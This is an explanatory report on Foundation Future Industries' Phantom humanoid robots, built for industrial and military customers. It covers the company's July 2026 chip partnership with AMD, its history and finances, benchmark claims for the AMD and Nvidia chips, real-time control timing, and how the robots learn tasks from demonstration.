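# Foundation's Phantom military humanoid robot and its AMD processors

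## What was announced in July 2026

Phantom is a line of humanoid robots that Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup, builds for heavy industry and armed forces. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in buildings and use tools designed for people. Foundation has produced two models. It demonstrated the first, the Phantom MK-1, through the middle of 2026. For the second, the Phantom MK-2, it chose processors from the American chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

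In July 2026, ZeroHedge, a financial news and commentary website, reported that a humanoid war robot had received an AI brain powered by AMD. The report traces back to a short Reuters story of July 23, in which Aishwarya Jain wrote that Foundation was partnering with AMD and would use AMD's chips to co-develop autonomous humanoid robots for military and industrial use. Nearly everything in the Reuters story came from Foundation or its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak.

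### The terms of the deal

Foundation planned to build the MK-2 with chips from AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 Series. Each chip combines a CPU for general-purpose computing, a GPU for parallel calculations, and an NPU for neural networks. A day after the Reuters story, The Next Web's *AMD teams up with Eric Trump-backed Foundation to build humanoid robots* (2026) reported that Foundation would also use AMD's FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure.

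Neither company disclosed what the deal was worth or how many chips it covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether AMD had won an order for thousands of processors or had agreed to help a small customer with its engineering. The production schedule suggests a smaller deal, at least for 2026. In its release on the processors, AMD (2026) dated the first customer samples to June 2026 and expected production only in the fourth quarter, so Foundation could have had little more than samples to work with in July.

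Pathak told Reuters that an industrial customer leases a robot for about $100,000 a year and the government buys a defence model for $300,000. The defence price is about twice what Foundation had been quoting for the older MK-1. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*, from spring 2026, put the MK-1 at approximately $150,000 a unit, with the same $100,000 lease. In June, Pathak told a reporter that long-term costs should fall below $20,000 a robot, according to Hiru News.

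Foundation also announced in July that it would open a factory in October able to build 5,000 robots a year, and that early in 2027 it would start work on a second with ten times that capacity. These plans fell short of the company's spring target of 10,000 robots in 2026, up from 40 in 2025, though nobody presented them as a reduction. Even at full speed from the first day, a factory that opens in October would make only about 1,250 robots by the end of the year.

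### The headline and the facts

As of July, no robot had received the AMD processors. The deal concerned a model that Foundation had not yet unveiled, and ZeroHedge's pictures showed the MK-1. The Next Web had reported in spring that the company expected the MK-2 in July, but Foundation presented it on November 18, according to *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026).

The phrase "war robot" is harder to judge. The defence jobs that Pathak described to Reuters were materials handling, which in practice means carrying supplies, and reconnaissance, which includes mapping the inside of buildings, an example he gives in Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Neither requires a weapon. In June he had also said that the company's pilot work with the US military covered handling weapons but not firing them, although he described weaponisation as part of the testing in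 Ukraine. At the start of June, eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* reported that Foundation hoped to begin unarmed trials with American forces within 12 to 18 months, which means the middle of 2027 at the earliest.

Still, the military ambition in ZeroHedge's headline was Foundation's own. A week before the AMD announcement, Pathak told WIRED that the company would unveil something connected with arming its robots "in the next couple of months" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*). The headline linked this ambition to a chip deal that included no weapons.

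The robotics industry uses the word "brain" loosely. KV Thanjavur Bhaaskar, who leads robotics in AMD's embedded division, says in Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC, open software* that AMD had been in the robot's body and was now "going after the brain". A processor runs the robot's software, and how well a Phantom can see, plan or handle a crate depends at least as much on that software as on the chip. Changing chip suppliers does not by itself give the robot new skills.

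### The vocabulary of the announcement

Foundation describes itself as the only company making dual-use humanoids for both heavy industry and defence. Dual-use products are intended for both civilian and military customers. The Next Web called the claim difficult to test because rivals make similar ones. The dual-use aim shapes the design, since robots face dust, rain and hard knocks in mines and ports as well as on a battlefield. Foundation rated the MK-2 IP67, which on the standard scale for electrical enclosures means that dust cannot get in and the machine survives a short spell under shallow water.

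News reports differ on what one figure in the July specification measures. The Next Web reported that the MK-2 tolerates 100G of vibration, where 1G is the acceleration due to Earth's gravity. Politis gives nearly the same number as the robot's tolerance for falls, up from 12 to 15G in the first model. Falls and continuous vibration pose different engineering problems, so a buyer would need to know which one Foundation tested.

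A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent movements it can make. An elbow has one, while a shoulder has three because it can swing forwards, lift sideways and rotate. The MK-1 has 19 in its upper body. For the MK-2, Foundation described coordinating 23 along with signals from touch sensors, and The Next Web links that number to the hands. More degrees of freedom allow finer handling but require the software to command more motors at once, which is part of why the choice of chip matters.

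Commands can come from the robot's own software or from a person controlling it remotely, often with a headset and hand controllers, which is called teleoperation. The MK-1 works independently at some times and under a supervising operator at others. A video of a humanoid stacking boxes can look the same whether software or a person is choosing the movements.

In his statement for AMD's launch, Pathak credited the new hardware with 2.5 times faster CPU inference and 3 times faster training than Nvidia's products. Inference means running a trained AI model, for example to turn camera images into a decision or a movement. Training is the earlier process that produces the model, and it takes much more computation. Nobody published the tests, the method or the names of the Nvidia parts. CPU speed may also be a poor measure of performance on the most important work, because robot makers generally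 run large AI models on GPUs or NPUs. The training claim is open to doubt too, because they usually train those models on machines in a data centre and not on the chip inside the robot.

### Foundation and its turn to defence

Pathak, Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc founded the company in April 2024. Pathak had run Synapse, a firm that connected banks with financial apps and filed for bankruptcy the same month. An estimated $85 million of customer money was missing after the collapse, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Pathak had faced no legal consequences and that there was no clear evidence of legal wrongdoing, but that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation into the collapse. Sethi heads Tribe Capital, the investment firm that led Foundation's first funding round,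 which raised $11 million. LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps and had co-founded Cobalt Robotics.

Foundation first pitched its robots for car factories. In June 2024 CNBC reported that the company had been raising money with exaggerated claims about General Motors. According to the fundraising material, GM had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million order. A GM spokesman replied that GM had never had any agreement with Foundation and called claims to the contrary "fabricated". LeBlanc confirmed GM's account and said he was embarrassed that the material existed. The episode is relevant to the AMD news because the young company again gained standing from a large company's name. Unlike GM, AMD has confirmed the relationship. Salil Raje, an AMD senior vice-president, commented publicly on the partnership, and AMD named Foundation among its robotics collaborators.

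Foundation gained some of its military business in 2024 by acquiring Boardwalk Robotics, which brought with it several government research awards. During 2025 the company made defence more central to its plans, while the MK-1, by the company's own account, was helping to build cars. By February 2026 it had sent two MK-1 robots to Ukraine for trials. In April the OECD's *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026) recorded news of Foundation's Pentagon research contracts. By then Eric Trump, a son of the US president, had invested in the company and become its chief strategy adviser. LeBlanc argued for the new direction by citing "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

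The company never stopped targeting factories, but its emphasis has varied with the occasion. In a December 7, 2026 release, Foundation Future Industries quoted Pathak as saying that its mission was unchanged and that it existed to build the best heavy industrial robots in the world. The same release announced two special advisers on defence strategy.

### Why AMD wanted a robot customer

Nvidia leads the market for robot computing. It sells Jetson modules, which are small computers that fit inside a machine, and Isaac, software that developers use to simulate a robot before building it. In August 2025 it launched the Jetson AGX Thor, a module for humanoids that The Independent's *Nvidia launches ‘robot brain’ for ultra-powerful AI humanoid machines* describes as 7.5 times faster than its predecessor. Many robotics startups already depend on these products. Their engineers write code for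 CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must convert it before it will run on another company's chips.

For decades, manufacturers have used AMD's reconfigurable chips for sensing, safety and motor control in industrial and surgical robots, but AMD lacked a place in the part of the machine that interprets images and decides what to do. It sought to enter that area at a company event in San Francisco on July 23, the day of the Foundation news, with the X100 processors, a set of ready-made modules called Kria, and a partner programme. Qualified robotics companies can join the programme for free, according to AMD (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AMD debuts next-generation AI infrastructure for frontier models, agentic workloads* (2026) mostly covers the new data-centre chips announced at the same event.

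The sales argument was freedom from "vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot switch suppliers without rewriting its software. In its Kria release, AMD (2026) offered tools that convert CUDA programs while keeping an average of 75% of the original code. That average comes from 15 sample programs totaling 1,199 lines. A working humanoid needs far more software, so the figure shows that conversion is possible but not what it would cost a company like Foundation.

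To compete with an incumbent that had so much software behind it, AMD needed robot makers who would publicly commit to building on its chips. Foundation was one of nine that AMD named at the launch, along with ABB and Universal Robots, which are both far more established in factories. It was also not AMD's first humanoid partner, since Mid-East.Info's *AMD CES 2026 Announcements* (2026) shows AMD preparing in January to present a humanoid with Generative Bionics. A military customer did suit the X100, because AMD lists aerospace and defence among the chip's intended uses and mentions unmanned systems. For AMD, though, the robot in the ZeroHedge headline was a small part of a large product launch.

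### From founding to December 2026

Foundation's plans had slipped again by the end of the year. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reported in November that initial production of the MK-2 would begin in early 2027. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) says the 5,000 robots were planned for 2027 and depended on a move to larger premises. By then the company was also short of cash, and two of its founders were in a legal dispute.

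- April 2024: Pathak, Sethi and LeBlanc found Foundation.
- June 2024: General Motors denies any agreement with the company.
- August 2024: Pathak announces $11 million in funding.
- 2024: Foundation acquires Boardwalk Robotics.
- During 2025: The company shifts its emphasis towards defence.
- January 2026: AMD introduces the X100 line.
- February 2026: Two MK-1 robots go to Ukraine for trials.
- April 23, 2026: The OECD's monitor records $24 million in Pentagon research contracts.
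- June 2026: AMD begins sending X100 samples to customers.
- July 23, 2026: Foundation announces the AMD partnership.
- October 30, 2026: Foundation fails to pay its staff on time, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*.
- November 18, 2026: Foundation unveils the MK-2.
- November 25, 2026: Foundation dismisses LeBlanc, its president.
- December 2, 2026: LeBlanc sues the company and Pathak.
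- December 7, 2026: Foundation names new directors and describes Cortex II, the AI control software for the Phantom, as its next step.

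## How AMD's chips would run a humanoid robot

According to ServeTheHome, the X100 is based on Strix Halo, the chip AMD sells in laptops and small desktops as the Ryzen AI Max+ 395. AMD adapted it for robots and other machines by extending its service life, widening its temperature range and adding its own robotics software. Most published speed figures for the X100 come from a PC with the older Ryzen chip.

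In its product brief for the series, AMD lists models with 8, 12 and 16 CPU cores. The cores use AMD's Zen 5 design. Each core works through instructions independently of the others and can handle two streams of them at once. In a robot, the CPU runs the operating system, plans movements and calculates balance.

The GPU has up to 40 compute units, which are blocks of circuits that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. AMD rates it at 29.7 teraflops, or 29.7 trillion calculations a second, in single precision (FP32), which stores each number in 32 bits. The NPU's rating is 50 TOPS, or 50 trillion operations a second. Each operation is one multiplication or addition in a neural network, and chipmakers usually count operations on 8-bit numbers, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable. Both are peaks, which the circuits reach only when data arrives fast enough to keep them all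 busy.

All three processors share up to 128 GB of memory. In many PCs the GPU has its own memory, and a program has to copy each camera image there before the GPU can work on it. On the X100, the GPU can read an image from the same place in memory where the CPU wrote it. AMD illustrates this with a short program that copies nothing. The memory delivers up to 273 GB a second, which is the width of its connection (256 bits, or 32 bytes) multiplied by 8,533 million transfers a second.

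The chip nominally draws 55 watts, and a robot maker can set it anywhere from 45 to 120. A higher setting makes the chip faster but drains the battery faster and produces more heat inside the robot.

### Which chip does what

AMD expects a humanoid to need other chips besides the X100. *人形机器人全身的算力，都被AMD承包了* (ZeR0, 2026) describes the company's plan by analogy with a body. The brain is Kria AI, a small circuit board that carries an X100 and handles perception and reasoning. The spine is the second-generation Versal AI Edge, which moves and processes sensor data at high speed. Zynq UltraScale+ chips control the joints, and Spartan UltraScale+ chips connect the sensors. Spartan is a plain FPGA, a chip made of reconfigurable circuits, while Versal and Zynq combine such circuits with ordinary processor cores.

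The division is looser in practice. AMD's *Fast, Efficient Processing, From Real-Time Control to AI Reasoning* lists Versal, Zynq and Spartan alike under spine, joints and sensing, so a robot maker can choose by price and number of motors. AMD's own developer kit uses just two of the parts. AMD says the kit plugs an X199, the 16-core model, into a board with a Spartan FPGA. According to theCUBE, the FPGA handles sensor aggregation, which means combining the signals of many sensors into one stream.

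Public accounts of the MK-2 mention the X100 and AMD's FPGAs but don't specify the FPGA family. The route described below is therefore AMD's general scheme, and the MK-2's may differ.

### From camera image to motor current

Suppose a worker tells a robot to pick up a box. The robot's cameras take 24 to 60 images a second, which *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) gives as the usual range for colour cameras. An FPGA collects the images, joint angles and touch readings, and passes them to the X100's memory.

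Software then has to find the box. One way is segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to each object. Macenski's *AMD Strix Halo Based SAM3 Semantic Navigation* reports running SAM3, a segmentation model, at 5 to 10 images a second on the GPU of the X100's PC counterpart. The robot therefore skips most of the camera's images at this step.

The robot then chooses how to move. Many recent robots do this with a vision-language-action model, an AI model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 such models and split each run into stages. The CPU resizes the images and turns the instruction into numbers. The GPU encodes the images, processes them together with the instruction, and generates the movements. On Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a full run took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, depending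 on the model.

A robot that made only one movement each time its model ran would be jerky, so these models output a chunk of future actions, between 5 and 50 in the models that Xu and colleagues tested. The robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the controller performs 20 actions a second. A model that takes 400 milliseconds to produce 50 actions can easily keep up, because those actions last two and a half seconds. But the later actions are based on an old image. If someone pushes a box aside while the arm is reaching for it, the arm keeps reaching for the place where the box used to be.

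Some developers reduce this problem by pairing a large model, which interprets the scene 5 to 10 times a second, with a small one that updates the robot's movements more often. Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia calculated that such a pair could raise the rate on Thor from 19 to almost 28 updates a second.

Each action is only a target, such as a position for the hand. Control software on the CPU works out how every joint must move to reach it without tipping the robot over, and repeats the calculation as new sensor readings come in. Legged robots commonly do this several hundred to a thousand times a second. AMD reports in its Kria release that a Bosch Rexroth industrial controller ran on the X100 with a cycle of 125 microseconds, or 8,000 cycles a second, well above the rate this step needs.

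The last loop runs beside the motor. An electric motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current, so the current determines how hard a finger presses on the box. A drive circuit measures the current, compares it with the target and adjusts the voltage. AMD's announcements don't include a rate for this loop, but electric drives commonly repeat it 10,000 to 20,000 times a second. At that rate, the loop runs more than a thousand times as often as the model that picks the movement.

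As an illustration, take a hand that moves at 1 metre per second. The distance it covers before the robot can react is its speed multiplied by the delay:

- After 1 millisecond, the hand has moved 1 millimetre.
- After 100 milliseconds, it has moved 10 centimetres.

A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds a vision-language-action model takes to answer, which is enough to crush the side of a cardboard box. An overshoot of 1 millimetre would only press a little harder on the cardboard. The model can therefore aim the hand, but the faster loops have to stop it at the moment of contact. *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026) gives a response time below 10 milliseconds for the MK-1, which would mean up to 1 centimetre of travel, but does not specify which loop the figure describes.

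### Why the hands need guaranteed timing

These loops need every delay to be short, not just the average. If a controller usually responds in 1 millisecond but occasionally takes 20, the hand in the example travels 2 centimetres without correction during each long delay. Engineers call this variation jitter, and they call a system deterministic if its delay has a known upper limit.

Hands are particularly sensitive to jitter because the fingers all act on the same object. If the thumb receives its new command a few milliseconds before the index finger, the forces no longer balance and the object turns or slides. According to Microchip's *Scalable FPGA Solutions for Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid hand can have two to four motors per finger, torque and position sensors, and touch sensors in the fingertips. On the MK-2, the controller has to synchronize 23 degrees of freedom.

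Touch leaves the robot less time to react. People reflexively tighten their grip when an object starts to slip and loosen it when the object gives way. Analog Devices' *Humanoid hand* calls for the same reflexes in a robot, computed close to the fingers. An object that slips free falls about 2 millimetres in 20 milliseconds and about 5 centimetres in 100, so the robot can still catch it if the controller reacts within 20 milliseconds, but has probably dropped it if the controller takes 100.

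An ordinary CPU has trouble providing such a guarantee. Its operating system switches each core between programs, a network message can interrupt the running program, and sometimes the data a program needs is not yet in the core's fast local memory. Each adds a delay that varies from one cycle to the next. AMD offers a version of Linux that limits these delays. According to CNX Software's *AMD launches Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 processors* (2026), AMD also supports Xen, software that divides one computer among several operating systems, so that a small system such as FreeRTOS can handle real-time control while Linux or Windows does everything else. These measures greatly reduce this jitter, but the programs still share the same memory and can slow each other down.

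An FPGA avoids most of the problem because it does not work through a list of instructions. The engineer configures its circuits for a particular calculation, and the signal passes through them in a fixed number of clock ticks. If a finger's control step takes 200 ticks on a chip running at 100 million ticks a second, the answer arrives after 2 microseconds, whatever the rest of the robot is doing. The engineer can also lay out the same circuit 23 times, so all the joints update together. Avnet, a distributor of AMD's chips, attributes the quick response of FPGAs to this parallel layout.

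Instead of an FPGA, many robot makers put a cheap microcontroller in each joint to run a single small program with predictable timing. That works well for one motor. An FPGA is more useful when dozens of motors and touch sensors have to share data within microseconds, as they do in a hand. Microchip and Avnet both sell FPGAs, so neither is a neutral source on how useful they are in a hand.

The Phantom's FPGA-based hand control may still be unfinished. The Next Web presented it as something the AMD partnership already allows, but The Robot Report (2026) wrote that Foundation was moving to the X100 and to "future FPGA-based hand control".

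### How memory limits the model

Whatever the rated speed of its circuits, a chip cannot run a model faster than it can read the model from memory. Jiang and colleagues express the limit in a simple formula for the time T that one step of a model takes:

T ≥ max(F / P, W / B)

If a step needs F calculations and the chip can do P per second, the calculations take F / P seconds. If the chip must also read W bytes and its memory bandwidth is B bytes per second, the reading takes W / B seconds. The longer of these two times determines how long the step takes. When the chip has to read all of a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for every output, it can produce at most B / W outputs a second.

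For example, a model with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits (2 bytes) each occupies 14 GB. Dividing 273 GB per second by 14 GB gives a limit of 19.5 outputs a second. With 4-bit weights, the same model occupies 3.5 GB and the limit rises to 78. Some models represent an arm movement as a series of tokens, small units of output produced one after another. If a movement takes seven tokens, the 16-bit version can produce fewer than three movements a second.

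AMD advertises that the X100 can hold models with more than 200 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size fills 100 GB and, by the same calculation, can produce fewer than three tokens a second, unless it reads only some of its weights for each token. It would fit on the robot's computer and might help plan a task, but it would be too slow to guide a moving hand.

Measurements by Xu and colleagues show how close a real system can come to the limit. One of the models they tested, VLA-0, has 3.75 billion 16-bit weights and writes each chunk as 208 tokens. At Thor's memory speed of 273 GB a second, the formula gives a minimum of 27.5 milliseconds per token, or 5.7 seconds per chunk, and the measured time was 6.3 seconds. The true minimum is somewhat lower, because the formula counts the whole model for every token, although the part that encodes images runs only once per chunk.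 On the Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395, which has the same silicon as the X100 and slightly slower memory, the formula gives 6.1 seconds, but the measured time was 17.9. Since the calculated minimums for the two machines are so close, most of the difference in measured time must come from software that used AMD's memory poorly.

In most newer models, a small network attached to the main one starts from random numbers and refines the whole chunk together, often in about ten passes, instead of generating it token by token. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied π0, a well-known model of this type. They found that arithmetic limits the large network that interprets the scene, at least on a desktop GPU, while memory limits the small one that generates the movements on every chip they profiled, so more teraflops would speed up only part of the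 work.

The formula gives a best case, and ordinary software is much slower. Jiang and colleagues calculated that Thor could run π0 in 53 milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues measured 246 milliseconds, or 163 after compiling the model (converting it into a form the chip runs more efficiently).

A robot could also send its images to a bigger computer. Jiang and colleagues found that a desktop graphics card reached over Wi-Fi would return results sooner than an onboard Thor unless the network was slow. A factory can usually provide good Wi-Fi, but an army has to expect jamming, which is the strongest reason to put the computer inside a military Phantom.

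### Foundation's speed claim

Foundation gave no details to support its claim of 2.5 times faster CPU inference and 3 times faster training than Nvidia, but one can work out which comparisons could make the claim true.

The CPU half of the claim is plausible. Xu and colleagues found that the AMD chip finished one part of the image and text preparation about five times faster than a core in Thor. But preparation is usually a small share of a model's running time, so the robot would not react 2.5 times sooner. The Robot Report describes Foundation as moving from both Intel and Nvidia, so the baseline may have been the computer in the company's earlier robot.

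Whether the training half of the claim holds depends on where the training happens. If Foundation meant training on the robot's own chip, the figures favour Nvidia's Thor, because developers train mostly in 16-bit formats, in which Thor's peak is more than four times that of the X100's silicon. AMD would then have a threefold lead only in 32-bit training or against an older Nvidia module. Foundation may instead have meant training on data-centre computers, since ZeR0 notes that AMD also offers its Instinct GPUs for training humanoids' models. The claim would then be about those computers rather than the X100, and faster training would shorten development without making the finished robot quicker.

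### AMD's speed claims

AMD's comparison at least names a rival. In its X100 release, AMD claims up to 3 times the peak FP32 performance of the Jetson T5000, which is the module inside Thor. The claim is accurate, and even modest. Xu and colleagues list these peaks, in trillions of calculations a second:

| Number format | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 29.7 | 8.1 |
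| 16-bit (FP16) | 59.4 | 258 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | none listed | 517 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | none listed | 1,035 |

AMD leads only in the first row, and robot models mostly use the number formats in the other rows. All 18 models in the study store some or all of their weights in 16 bits. Shorter numbers take less memory, so the chip reads them faster, and a circuit can process more of them at once. AMD presents the FP32 figure as an advantage for signal processing, for example in medical ultrasound. Precise arithmetic can be useful in a robot too. Analog Devices' *Beyond TOPS* mentions calibration and other classical algorithms alongside AI models that run at low precision.

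Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion FP4 calculations a second, twice the table's figure, and *How does NVIDIA's Jetson Thor compare with other robot brains* (Ouellette, 2025) gives the same number. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights that developers have set to zero in a regular pattern. A model without that pattern gets the table's figure at best.

Low precision can also make a robot fail more often. Zhou and colleagues reduced OpenVLA, an older model with 7 billion weights, to 4 bits. It ran 14% faster, but its average success rate on simulated tasks fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. Low precision doesn't necessarily save battery power either. *LoopQ* (2026) tested models on Thor through complete simulated tasks, and compressing the weights never lowered the total energy used.

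### What independent tests found

Xu and colleagues provide the best available evidence, since they ran the same models on Thor and on the PC version of AMD's chip. With the models as their developers released them, Thor was faster in 15 of 19 configurations. The AMD chip won the other four, among them SmolVLA, a small model from the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers then applied faster software where it existed. These are times per run in milliseconds:

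| Model | Thor, before | AMD, before | Thor, after | AMD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 191 | 140 | 66 | 78 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 119 | 297 | 46 | 258 |
| π0.5 | 318 | 631 | 44 | 347 |

GR00T is Nvidia's own model for humanoids, so one would expect it to suit Nvidia's chips. π0.5, the successor to π0, comes from the startup Physical Intelligence, and on that model the gap grew from a factor of two to almost eight. Much of the gap comes from software. The fastest program for these two models, which merges many small calculations and uses 4-bit weights, runs only on the Jetson. On the AMD chip, the image-encoding part of π0.5 ran in 32 bits, which the GPU's fastest type of circuit doesn't support. AMD could close some of the gap with better software, and the tests ran the models on the GPU without using the NPU. Until someone writes that software, a company that moves a robot from Thor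 to the X100 can expect many models to run more slowly.

In the product brief, AMD reports its own test, in which the X100 ran five robot models 1.3 times as fast as the Jetson AGX Orin at 16-bit precision and similar power. Orin is the generation before Thor, and Zhou and colleagues found it 3.7 times slower than Thor on π0. A chip 1.3 times as fast as Orin would still be much slower than Thor.

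In its Kria release, AMD says π0.5 can answer in under 100 milliseconds, based on a test by a company called embedL. In independent tests by Xu and colleagues, the fastest run on AMD's chips took 347 milliseconds. AMD's claim could be true, since software changes alone cut Thor's time from 318 milliseconds to 44. But AMD left out the precision, the number of camera images and the power setting, so nobody can repeat the test.

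Nvidia's figures also need careful reading. The company says that Thor produces 120 action tokens a second with π0.5. If an action token means one action in a chunk of 50, each run of the model counts as 50 tokens, and Thor completes a run every 417 milliseconds. That is close to the 405 milliseconds that Xu and colleagues measured for full chunks before any optimisation.

### The forklift benchmark

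AMD's strongest result is about meeting control deadlines. *From Benchmarks to Behavior* (AMD, 2026) describes a simulated forklift that moves pallets through a warehouse while a large AI model checks for hazards. AMD reports "up to 3.4x better real-time reliability" than the T5000, meaning that the forklift's control software missed fewer deadlines over ten missions. The X100's silicon also had up to 1.6 times as much spare CPU capacity. This is evidence of a real advantage, because a robot has to keep planning and steering while its AI model is running, and a busy CPU can cause missed deadlines even when the GPU is fast.

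The result has limits. AMD commissioned the test from Open Navigation, a robotics software company, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that it used a mini PC instead of a finished X100 board. The mini PC ran at 120 watts, more than twice the X100's nominal 55, and nobody has shown that the lead holds at the lower power. The ratio also doesn't show how often either machine was late. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, reads the figures as results for one workload, not as a general ranking. Because a forklift has no legs or fingers to control, the test comes closest to the Phantom's planning and navigation.

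An important strength of the benchmark is that anyone can repeat it. Macenski's *Open Navigation's Robotics Workload Benchmark Release* describes the code as open and invites others to run it on their own hardware.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison for the Phantom would combine the methods of these studies. Testers would set a production X100 board and a T5000 to the same power limit, run the same model on the same tasks, and measure the electricity each actually draws. *LoopQ* shows how strict such a comparison can be. Its tests used the same scripts, random starting points and model files on every machine, and a digital fingerprint verified that the files were identical.

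Each chipmaker should be free to use its best software, because customers would use it too. Speed should count only if the robot still completes the task, so that a company cannot win by cutting precision so far that the hand drops things. The testers should also run everything at once, as in the forklift benchmark, with the cameras, balance, hands and AI model all working. They should publish the slowest response times along with the average, because a single late command can make a humanoid fall.

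Foundation could run the same grasping task on a Phantom with its old computer and on one with the X100, then publish the success rates and reaction times. Buyers would learn more from those results than from any comparison of chips.

### When the X100 became available

In January, AMD planned to ship X100 samples in the first half of 2026, according to CNX Software, and the June deliveries narrowly met that schedule. The fourth-quarter date for volume production also applied to the Kria modules, which partner companies build, and to general sale of the developer kit. A robot maker that wanted to start earlier could have written and tested most of its software on a PC with the sibling chip, as AMD's own engineers did.

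No published source shows an MK-2 running on an X100. In July, 刘 wrote that Foundation "plans" to use the processors, and The Robot Report said the company was still migrating to them. The Next Web described the MK-2 as engineered around AMD's silicon from the start, but a robot can have space and wiring for a chip long before the chip controls it. Foundation could settle this by naming the processor in the robot it unveiled in November and showing it at work.

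## How the robot learns tasks and how much it does alone

An MK-2 can do only what its software has learned, no matter which chip runs that software. Its ability to pick up a box comes from the weights of its AI model, which engineers can copy between computers as a file. A faster chip lets the robot react sooner and run a larger model, but someone still has to train that model.

### Learning from demonstration

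Most developers now teach robots to handle objects through learning from demonstration, or imitation learning. Suppose a customer wants a Phantom to move crates from a pallet to a shelf. The work has four steps:

1. A person performs the task, usually by teleoperating the robot.
2. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands, all with matching times. At 30 images a second, a 30-second demonstration produces 900 images from each camera.
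3. Engineers train a model to predict the operator's next movements from the current image, the joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the crate on the shelf".
4. Engineers let the model control the robot and count how often it succeeds, including with crates and positions that were not in the recordings.

In the simplest form of the third step, the training program adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of (a − â)², where a is the operator's movement and â is the model's prediction. This works poorly when there are two good ways to do something. If the operator walked the robot around a post on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the post. Newer models such as π0 and SmolVLA avoid this by learning to turn random numbers into one plausible movement instead of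 an average of them.

Developers build a vision-language-action model from a model that has already learned from images and text, and so can tell a crate from a pallet. They then train it on recordings from many robots, and sometimes videos of people working, before training it on the task they want. Skills can carry over from one robot to another. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, could do tasks it had seen demonstrated only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot. Training on this broader data first is a large part of why developers can now teach some tasks with dozens of demonstrations.

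### How small errors grow

Operators usually succeed in the recordings, so the training data contains few examples of recovering from a mistake. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera image no longer quite matches anything in the recordings. The model then predicts the next movement a little less accurately, which moves the hand further from the recorded positions.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Say the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps, and in the worst case never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most:

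ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step and never recovers from a mistake, it will average about 5 bad steps per attempt at a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.1. Without recovery, the number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length, which is one reason a robot may pick up a crate reliably and still fail to unload a truck.

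Predicting movements in chunks gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes, but the robot then relies on an old image for longer. A more direct remedy is to collect data from the model's own mistakes. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the partly trained model act, asking an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and retraining it with those answers included.

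Foundation planned to do something similar. Before the first MK-1 deliveries, Pathak told Asplund in the interview *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics* that a person should take over when the model makes a wrong prediction, so that the customer's production line keeps moving. The company would then label the recording of the correction and train the model on it. These recordings are especially useful because they begin where the robot was about to fail.

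In reinforcement learning, the robot practises a task. Software scores each attempt and makes the actions that led to good scores more likely, so the robot can become faster or more reliable than its teacher. Practice on a real robot is slow because someone has to put the crate back after every attempt, and a bad attempt can break something. Developers therefore teach walking and balance mostly in simulation, and often combine practice with demonstrations to teach a robot to use its hands.

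Physical Intelligence described one such combination in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its model first learned from demonstrations. Robots then attempted the tasks on their own while people corrected some of their mistakes, and a second network estimated how far each robot was from finishing. The model learned to prefer actions that brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

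### What Foundation says about Cortex II

According to Foundation's December release, Cortex II understands its surroundings, takes instructions in plain language and learns new skills by demonstration. Foundation Future Industries calls it the step that "turns a strong machine into a capable worker", which implies that the MK-2 is mainly a strong machine without it. The software's status is unclear. The release says Cortex II comes "next", after the robot, but *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026) said in November that the company had introduced the two together. Both can be true if Foundation has announced the software but not finished it.

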